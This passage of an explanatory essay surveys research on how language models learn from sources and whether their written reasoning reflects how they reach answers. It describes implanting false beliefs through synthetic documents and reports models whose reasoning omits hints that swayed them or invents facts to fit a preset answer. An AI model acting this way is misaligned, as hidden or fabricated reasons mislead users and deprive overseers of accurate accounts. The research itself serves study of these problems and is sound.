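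2. In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions, and separately saw questions and answers that used only the aliases. For one tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition. If the definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". For another tag, the answers never fitted.
3. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions. These introduced new aliases for people who hadn't appeared in the first stage, and the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable.
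4. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more of these questions in line with the definition when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, each with new aliases and tags. Training losses were practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the difference wasn't due to the model learning one kind better as text. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

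One result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues doesn't fit. They also included definitions with a tag that the model hadn't seen in the first stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, which disappeared when they trained on both stages' data together.

How could training affect what the model learns from later text? A training step on a definition $d$ moves the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L_d$, where $L_d$ is the loss on the definition and $\eta$ is the size of the step. To a first approximation, the loss on a related question $q$ then changes by

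$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, \nabla_\theta L_q \cdot \nabla_\theta L_d$$

Learning a definition helps the model answer a matching question to the extent that their gradients point the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, these gradients were more aligned for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one, even for people the model had not yet seen. They aren't sure what causes the alignment.

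The model apparently gave less weight to the unreliable source while learning from it, rather than when answering. To test whether the model instead stored every definition equally and recalled each one's tag when asked a question, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the tag from the model's internal vectors while it was answering. The classifier did no better than chance.

During training, the model does weigh the reliability of sources. It gave more weight to a tag if the tag's definitions agreed with the rest of the training text. But by that standard, a textbook that repeated the accepted view of ulcers would have looked reliable, and a pathologist who reported bacteria would not.

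In a further experiment, the researchers made the tags right in only 95% of cases, so a few definitions with the trusted tag contradicted the questions and answers about their alias. The model relied more on these false definitions than on true ones with the distrusted tag, and the source's general record thus outweighed the evidence about individual definitions.

Learned trust may also matter less in ordinary prose, where nothing separates reliable from unreliable claims nearly as cleanly as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags separated definitions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of invented documents that all supported the same false claim. The models adopted the claim about as much whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. They adopted it somewhat less when everyday words replaced technical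 language, though this also made the documents vaguer. But because the documents all agreed, the models could not have learned from them that one institution was more reliable than another.

### When correct and incorrect answers are equally common

Even without any sign of who is reliable, a model might favor true statements because they fit together. Correct solutions to arithmetic problems all follow the same rules, so each one helps to predict the others, while careless mistakes share no such pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each presented once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

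The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A model that only matched the frequencies in its text would give the correct solution a 50% probability in both versions.

Measuring this is harder than it looks. Most studies compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and count how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors and the model can't predict which one the text contains. If it gives the correct answer 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over the errors, each error gets about 4%. The correct answer wins the comparison easily, although the model has no preference for being right. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have produced:

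$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A share of 50% means no preference, however many errors are possible. The table gives the results in percent.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: pairwise test | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
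| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution beat an even split by 9 points, compared with about 37 points in the pairwise test. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors, because a small model gives some probability to strings that never occurred in its training text, and the sum counts all of these as errors. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a related set of problems with no errors, its share on a similar measure was only 64.1%.

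The model did not prefer the correct rule to the consistent false one. The shares of pairs in which it preferred the correct solution were just below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. When Krestnikov made the false rule's solutions four times as common as the correct ones, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

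Krestnikov has withdrawn three of the bolder claims he made in an earlier version of the preprint. They were that models reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is, that they prefer consistent errors to the truth, and that the preference for correct answers over random errors appears at every size. His main evidence for the first claim was that pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when he used two false rules instead of one. But the share of the correct answer stayed at about 48%, so accuracy rose only because the errors' probability was divided between more strings. The title still refers to compression, but he now calls compression a motivation, not something he measured.

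The correct answer's share seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. With models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov chose each error by a hidden pattern. When the pattern depended on a single digit of the problem, which the model could learn, the correct answer's share fell to about 43 to 45%, compared with about 55 to 57% when the errors were random. However, the lower share could also mean that the model was less sure of the arithmetic, and the correct answer still beat the particular error in the text. One false rule of a different kind also lost to the correct answer, 44.4% to 55.6%, which Krestnikov can't explain.

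This single-author preprint tested small models on mostly artificial text and makes no claims about commercial models. Within those limits, the result with random errors is a weak form of weighing evidence. The text gave each problem one correct and one incorrect answer, so counting answers would have produced a tie, and the model's preference must have come from something else, presumably the other problems. But this kind of evidence favours whatever is regular, whether or not it is true. The theory that stress and acid cause ulcers was also regular, with an explanation, a treatment and generations of doctors who gave the same account.

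### Claims that the text marks as false

False claims often appear in texts that reject them. Fact-checkers quote rumours to refute them, and textbooks describe discarded theories. A model that followed the meaning of such a text would learn that the claim is false. If training mainly strengthens the wording, the same text could make the model more likely to repeat the claim as true.

Slocum and colleagues tested this with their invented documents. At the top of each one, they put a notice stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. The notices weakened the effect of training on absurd claims but made little or no difference on more plausible ones. Yet the model readily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked about them directly.

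Harry Mayne and colleagues later named this effect Negation Neglect. Their best-known example is a set of about 10,000 documents which claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and three other sets of invented claims. Adding strongly worded disclaimers before and after the text had no consistent effect. The model identified the claims as fictional in 0 to 22% of its answers after training with the disclaimers, and in 1 to 30% after training without them.

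This may be partly because a disclaimer is short and the document is long. Nearly all the loss comes from the document's own sentences, and the model predicts them better if it makes the claim more probable in general. Learning to make the claim probable only after a disclaimer would fit the training text equally well, but according to Penman's summary of Mayne and colleagues, this solution is unstable and further training moves the model away from it.

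Penman showed that the weights can nevertheless store a claim as fiction. He trained an additional network, Goggles, to alter a model's weight updates while the model learns from documents. Models trained with Goggles identified the claims as fictional in 76 to 94% of answers, even though the documents had no disclaimers. So, at least in this one small model, the problem comes from how ordinary training handles disclaimers.

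Enkhbayar (2025) found a similar pattern with code. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, he trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on insecure code. Afterwards, 83.3% of its programs contained the insecure patterns, up from 16.7%. When every training example came with a warning such as "DO NOT USE", the figure was 76.7%, and he concludes that the warnings gave practically no protection. But every program written by the model trained with warnings also included the warning. It had learned to write bad code and label it as bad, which isn't the same as taking the code to be good. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 30 programs per condition, which would be too few to rule out a moderate effect of the warnings.

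The form of the denial may matter. In an informal forum post, the user gabeorosan reports that simply stating that a document is false had little effect, while naming a known fiction author as its source, or quoting a credible expert who called it false, made the model accept the claim much less. Nobody has reviewed these experiments. If they hold up, models may learn from denials that look like those in ordinary text, where experts contradict people and novelists invent things. Slocum and colleagues also found one method that worked, which was to train the model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend that a false claim was true. Without the instruction, the trained model no longer asserted the claim.

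*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning models on text that includes 5 to 10% false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. The results on disclaimers suggest that the label alone would do little. The correction could help more because it gives the model a true statement to repeat.

A disclaimer is itself a human answer, since it states that the claim is false without giving observations that count against it. These experiments therefore don't test whether models weigh first-order evidence in training. But they are evidence against the idea that training tallies what each document asserts. If it did, a document that calls Sheeran's victory an invention should make the model less likely to say he won, but it seems to have made the model more likely to say so.

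### Does an implanted claim survive contrary evidence?

A model trained on a false claim might still reject it later because of everything else it has learned. Slocum and colleagues tested this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, based on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true. The researchers trained the model being tested on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Another language model then judged whether the tested model's answers fitted the false claim or the truth.

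The trained models did more than repeat the claims. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used that temperature when it wrote oven software. A false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The claims had much wider effects when the documents were varied than when they only paraphrased one description. But the documents also described some consequences of each claim, so a model may have repeated some consequences instead of inferring them.

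In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a much weaker link between what a model says and what it does. They trained eight models on false documents, then had them play a card game about capital cities in which their factual answers determined their moves. On direct questions, the models chose the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. Another test used misleading Facebook posts about arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Posts with misleading wording led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson even when the posts kept the number at 24 instead of inflating it, so the wording evidently had an effect separate from that of the figure.

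These results may be compatible, because the tasks and training documents were different. They show that a model's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to how far it has connected a claim with the other information it has stored.

How well training instils a claim in a model depends on how plausible the claim was to the model beforehand. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, and this explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So earlier learning does make new claims harder to instil. This may be because of evidence, since a false law of gravity conflicts with facts about orbits, or just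 because an enormous number of texts state the inverse square law.

Models trained on more plausible claims kept agreeing with them under most challenges. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and asking it to answer from common sense and first principles, reduced its agreement with the claim only slightly. In four-turn debates, another model pointed out contradictions, but the trained models mostly kept their position and often argued back. Giving a reasoning model more time to think also had little effect, and it changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

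The researchers also presented the models with true facts that were incompatible with the false claim. This comes close to directly testing whether models weigh first-order evidence, and they did badly. Their responses typically accepted both the facts and the false claim, with vague remarks that the matter needed a nuanced understanding.

A full and authoritative account of the truth did substantially reduce the models' agreement with the false claim when a simulated web search returned it. But a search result supporting the false claim swayed the original model, which had never been trained on that claim, by a comparable amount for most types of claim. The true account had less effect when a user supplied it, and least when it appeared in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The models were responding at least partly to how authoritative the text looked, although the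 names of institutions in the training documents had hardly affected their answers.

The model learned all these claims in a short, concentrated stage at the end of training, from documents that agreed with each other. In pretraining, claims and the objections to them are mixed together over trillions of tokens. Objections might have more influence there, or the model might learn whichever side appears more often. Slocum and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents before most false claims began to take hold, and few scientific observations that contradict an accepted view appear in that many texts.

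## Does reasoning before the answer make the answer rest on evidence?

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can spread its evaluation of a claim over many forward passes, and it need not have reached its conclusion during training. It could list the observations for and against the claim, compare them and then answer. It is therefore natural to assume that models weigh evidence when they reason first and repeat human answers when they don't.

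Reasoning before the answer does not make the answer rest on evidence if the reasoning only helps the model find an answer it had already stored, or if the model settles on an answer first and then writes reasoning that has no effect on it. Researchers have found examples of both.

### Reasoning when there is nothing to work out

The chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2018. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the year as 2019 when it had to answer immediately and 2018 when it could reason first. This difference is unexpected, because a model can only recall the year and the reasoning contained no useful facts. It only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run.

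The example comes from *Thinking to Recall* by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026). They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Users can switch reasoning on and off in all three, so each model had the same stored knowledge in both settings. They asked 1,000 varied factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which covers facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse.

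The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in 5 out of 100 attempts, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Pass@$k$ with a high $k$ shows whether the model can produce the answer, even if it rarely does.

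Reasoning raised pass@$k$ for all three models on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of $k$. Reasoning therefore led to some correct answers that the models practically never gave without it.

The SimpleQA-Verified questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps gained no more from reasoning than the other questions did. If reasoning helped by breaking a question into steps, these questions should have gained the most. But there were few of them, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

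### "Let me think."

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Gekhman and colleagues replaced it with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, and then had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
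| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 of the others, so the comparison is approximate. Still, most of the gain on a single attempt seems not to have required meaningful text. Over many attempts, filler never did as well as real reasoning.

The length of the filler affects performance, since the model did worse when "Let me think." appeared only once than when it was repeated. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then fell as it got longer. Being in reasoning mode might also help, whatever the reasoning contains.

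Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra tokens as a way around the limited depth of a forward pass. But as in Greenblatt's tests, filler mainly lets the network do more computation in parallel, so the gain is unlikely to come from a long chain of inferences. It seems more plausible that the extra tokens allow a wider search for a stored fact.

### Recalling one fact to find another

Models also benefited from the content of their reasoning, which rarely included a derivation but often listed related facts or candidate answers. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but correctly named Birendra when it first listed the kings in order.

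Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed those that restated the question or identified the answer, and gave the rest to Gemini with its reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the improvement in pass@$k$ and helped much more than meaningless text of the same length. In the Nepal example, Gemini could name the tenth king from a list that left him out.

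They call this factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for people to recall. The list could still mention the correct answer in another context, which may explain some of the benefit. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the list helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

Priming can also lead a model to a wrong answer. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in all the reasoning they had sampled. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but 26.4% were correct when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

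Hard questions could explain much of this difference, since a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared different attempts at the same question and still found fewer correct answers after false facts. They based this on fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain because some groups contained only ten attempts, and random variation in groups that small also flattens a fitted line.

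If false facts do lead to false answers, the answer depends on what the model writes first, but that isn't the same as weighing evidence. For example, naming the first nine kings of Nepal helps the model find the tenth in a list that people have already written down, but those nine names are hardly evidence about the tenth.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested more directly whether reasoning retrieves stored facts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

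A fact counted as stored if the model, given the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears, could complete the sentence or answer a question about it without reasoning. It had to succeed in more than half of eight attempts at either task. The test for whether a fact was known was harder. The model had to answer four separate questions without the article, two in the direction of the original text (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

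GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, they failed on only 11 to 12%.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. If a model had a 93% chance of passing each of the four questions independently, it would pass all four only about 75% of the time. But this can't explain why recall varied so much with the kind of fact. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular articles and 94.5% of those from the least popular. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most popular articles, but only 63.3% of those from the least popular.

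Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between forward and reverse questions from about 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than forward ones in a multiple-choice test, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce. This suggests that at least part of the reversal curse in current models is a problem of recall.

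The clearest evidence that reasoning aids retrieval is that it helps much more with facts the model has stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but didn't know without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues report that it recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts the model hadn't stored, though a caption in their paper gives 5 to 15%. If the model were working out answers from other information, it should have recovered more of these, but it may have lacked the information it needed. Those it did recover may include inferences, educated guesses and stored facts that the test missed.

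When a model reasons before answering a simple factual question, the reasoning therefore seems mostly to help it retrieve a human answer. Other kinds of question can be different. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1% on trivia, but from 25.9% to 80.9% on competition mathematics. The model evidently had to work out most of those mathematical answers. Another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, improved by about 14 points on both trivia and mathematics. But it already scored 71.6% on the mathematics with an empty reasoning section, perhaps because it worked through the problems in its answer instead.

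### Cutting reasoning short and inserting mistakes

Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. Better answers after reasoning don't show that the reasoning is faithful. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between the written text, the computation inside the network, and the amount of extra computation, and points out that most experiments change several of these at once. Wang argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning inside the network rather than in the text. The filler experiment shows why the distinction matters, because it kept the extra computation but removed the text's meaning.

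Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several tests that researchers still use. In one, they cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as it does after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences probably didn't determine it.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose the wrong option, so its answer depended on the written step.

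In a 175-billion-parameter model, reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Larger models generally relied on their reasoning less, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it. Filler didn't improve accuracy in 2023, but it helps Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because newer models are trained to reason at length.

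Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut short the reasoning of two much newer models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal vectors, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model forced to answer near the start usually gave its eventual final answer. The text didn't indicate that answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers were close to chance at first and improved as the reasoning went on.

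The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the forced answers and the reader's predictions became accurate. The difference would be zero if the two improved at the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 apparently needed its reasoning to answer the science questions, but the result for GPT-OSS is less clear. Sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift in the answer, so these passages probably reflected real changes in the model's answer.

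The test format could explain why the models' MMLU answers were fixed so early, even though reasoning improves recall on other tests. MMLU offers four options, so a model only has to recognise the right one, whereas SimpleQA-Verified requires it to produce the answer itself.

### Deciding before the first word

A model may even settle on an answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether it is plausible that the footballer Kylian Mbappé "went in studs up". They took each model's internal vectors from just before the reasoning began and calculated one average for the questions it went on to answer yes and another for those it went on to answer no. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the network that may represent the coming answer.

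They measured how well this direction predicted the answer by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing would score 0.5. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, the score was about 0.99 or higher in all five models. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped the models most on logical deduction, as one would expect if they worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

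Cox and colleagues then pushed the vectors towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to fit the new one. For example, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

However, an early answer isn't always final. When the researchers replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time. So a model can have an answer without any reasoning, and still change that answer to follow bad reasoning in the text. All five models had at most 9 billion parameters and no special training to reason. In a reasoning model, pushing the vectors rarely changed the answer.

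### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often for the new question and justified that choice with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained to reason also didn't mention many of the hints that had changed their answers.

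This test can be too strict. Reasoning that leaves out a hint the model used is incomplete, but the model might still rely on that reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it.

Models sometimes adapt their reasoning to their answer even when nobody has planted a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models comparison questions much like the one about Eisenhower and Orwell, in both directions. A model that says one film came out later than another should answer no when asked the reverse. Some models instead gave the same answer to both questions and cited different release dates for the same film to support it.

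In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it usually said no again, this time arguing that it makes little sense to call one place south of another on a different continent.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted only fairly clear cases, in which a model was right much more often on one question in a pair than on the other and tended towards yes or no on questions of that type. They found this in 13.5% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. The problem is much rarer in models trained to reason, at least on these questions. Some of the inconsistency could also come from the wording, which might lead a model to recall a different date before it reaches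 an answer.

Accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the steps that a model's answer depends on with the steps that logically support it. Let $q$ be the question, $A$ all the written steps, $Y$ the answer and $\sigma$ a smallest set of steps from which the answer follows. The information that the steps provide about the answer then splits into two parts:

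$$I(Y; A \mid q) = I(Y; \sigma \mid q) + I(Y; A \setminus \sigma \mid q, \sigma)$$

The last term is zero if the supporting steps account for all of the answer's dependence on the text, and positive if steps outside the stated argument also influence the answer. Liu and colleagues found that models were consistently less certain of an answer when this hidden dependence was greater, but its relationship to correctness was weak or inconsistent.

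### Faithful reasoning can still repeat human answers

Suppose a model trained on text from before 1980 writes, "Medical textbooks attribute ulcers to stress and acid, so the cause is stress and acid." Its reasoning could be faithful, meaning that its conclusion depends on the reasoning it wrote. If a researcher changed "stress and acid" to "bacteria" in the first half of the sentence, the model would probably change its conclusion. But it would still be repeating a human answer.

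An answer rests on evidence through written reasoning only if the evidence affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer. Cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it tests only whether the reasoning affects the answer. These tests can't show whether a model would have written different reasoning if the clinical observations had been different.

Factual priming might make a widely accepted error harder for a model to avoid. A model trained on texts from before 1980 and reasoning about ulcers would probably first recall the facts those texts most often connected with them, such as facts about stomach acid, antacids and stressful jobs. Recalling these might make "stress and acid" easier to retrieve as the answer. The model would recall a pathologist's report of bacteria only if something in the question or the reasoning pointed to it. Nobody has tested this on such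 a question, but the rare facts in Calderon and colleagues' study were the hardest to recall.

Written reasoning is more likely to rest on evidence when the prompt supplies that evidence. The model then doesn't have to recall the relevant observations, and changing a test result or number in the prompt can directly change its conclusion. The answer to the television problem came from the figures, because no text listed it.

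### Reasons given after the answer

If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have caused the answer. Let $y$ be the answer and $r$ the explanation. The model produces them with the probability

$$P(y, r \mid q) = P(y \mid q)\, P(r \mid q, y)$$

The first factor doesn't contain $r$, because the model has already produced $y$ when it writes the reasoning. When the reasoning comes first, the probability is $P(r \mid q)\,P(y \mid q, r)$, so the answer can depend on the reasoning, though it doesn't have to.

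An explanation given after the answer may still be accurate, because the network could have taken the same considerations into account before it answered. Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal diagnosis of preeclampsia is a possible example. But Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 described a method it hadn't used, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

Chatbots that reason first often write a separate explanation for the user in their final answer, and that explanation can leave out parts of the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on models with public weights and found that they acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. The measured rates also depended on which classifier judged whether a model had acknowledged the hint.

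Explanations written after an answer can still be useful to the reader. If a model guesses that a theorem is true and then writes a valid proof, the reader can check the proof and has excellent evidence for the theorem. The model's next answer could also rest on the proof. If the user asks the model to check its claim before answering again, the new answer could rest on that check.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

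A conclusion that a model reaches in writing can later become an immediate answer. Suppose a developer has a model reason about a question many times, keeps only the final answers, and trains a model to give them at once. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives each answer as often as it occurs in the text. Its probability for the answer $y$ then approaches

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid q) = \sum_r P_{\text{old}}(r \mid q)\, P_{\text{old}}(y \mid q, r)$$

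The sum covers all the reasoning the original model might have written. If 80 of 100 attempts by the original model ended with the answer that bacteria cause ulcers, the trained model would give that answer immediately about 80% of the time.

In 2024, Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta showed that this can work for some kinds of reasoning. In one test, a model rewrote questions to remove the user's opinion, then answered them. After it was trained to give those answers directly to the original questions, it was less swayed by users' opinions. But the same method failed for chain-of-thought reasoning on school mathematics problems. Some reasoning apparently takes too many steps for a model to answer a new problem immediately.

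Ma and Hewitt provide weaker evidence. They let GPT-OSS-20B reason before answering trivia questions and rewarded it for correct answers. Its score on trivia questions it hadn't been trained on rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On many questions that only the trained model got right, it stated the answer earlier in its reasoning instead of reasoning more deeply. This looks more like better recall than like the model storing in its weights a conclusion it previously had to reason out in text. The model may also have become better at judging when it didn't need to think for long.

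Even where such training works, the model may only have memorised the conclusions, so a test of its judgement would have to use claims that weren't in the training data.

### When models write the training text

Developers now train models on large amounts of text written by other models, including worked solutions, rewritten web pages and invented conversations, but few publish how much they use. In December 2024, Microsoft reported that model-written text made up about 40% of the training mixture for its Phi-4 model, and that web pages rewritten by models made up another 15%. These figures are nearly two years old, and Phi-4 was unusual because Microsoft designed it around such data. Training data also includes text that people publish on the web without saying that a model wrote it.

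Model-written text makes "human answer" a less exact term, though most model-written answers probably still come from something people wrote. If a model rewrites an encyclopedia article as questions and answers, a later model that learns those answers is repeating a human answer indirectly. The extra documents add little independent support, because they share the errors of both the article and the model that rewrote it.

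But a model might also have reached the answer itself, for example by working through a mathematical problem and checking the result. A later model that repeats this answer is still retrieving it, even though no person wrote it. To apply the counterfactual definition, we therefore have to count every answer stated in the training text as part of $H$, whether a person or a model wrote it. If the earlier model had made an unnoticed mistake in its proof, the later model would repeat that mistake as readily as one made by a person.

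The result can be different if we consider the two models together. If the evidence had pointed the other way, the earlier model might have reached another conclusion, and the later model would then have learned that one instead. Like Hardwig's chains of testimony, a chain of models could lead back to one that examined the evidence, but it could also lead back to a textbook or to a model that guessed.

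## How do models judge questions that no human text answers?

If a model does better than chance on questions that no person or earlier model has answered, it can't be retrieving the answers, but it may still rely on what people wrote about similar cases. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. A model that has stored this figure can answer "probably not" when asked whether a new drug in trials will reach the market, and it will usually be right. This counts as weighing evidence under the counterfactual definition, because the answer would change if most drugs succeeded, but the model has used no information about the drug itself.

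In some studies, researchers put evidence in the prompt and ask the model what follows from it. In others, they ask about events, experiments or theorems whose outcome nobody knew when the model's training ended.

### Bayes' rule as a standard

Researchers compare a model's updates with Bayes' rule, which the earlier example about ulcers used in logarithmic form. Without logarithms, the rule for a hypothesis $h$ and new evidence $e$ is

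$$\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)}$$

The last fraction, the Bayes factor, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a drug suppresses a certain gene in lung cancer cells, or odds of 1 to 4. Someone then finds that the drug suppresses the gene in a related type of cell, a result that is six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

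If a second website reports the same experiment, the probability should stay at 60%. The second report would agree with the first whether or not the hypothesis is true, so its Bayes factor is 1. The order of the evidence shouldn't matter, because multiplying the factors in any order gives the same product.

*BASIL* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model follows Bayes' rule. Researchers ask the model for its prior probability and for the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, then compare the posterior calculated from these with the one the model gives. This tests only consistency, so a model with absurd estimates could pass. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models are more consistent, even with only pretraining. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence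 in the prompt, though it concludes that current models with suitable tools could already make complex updates.

One such violation depends on the order of the evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models roughly followed Bayes' rule when they judged whether to convict a defendant. But when weak evidence of guilt came after strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply, even if the prompt included an instruction to update by Bayes' rule. Weak evidence should still raise the probability a little. The models behaved as if they were averaging the evidence instead of adding it up.

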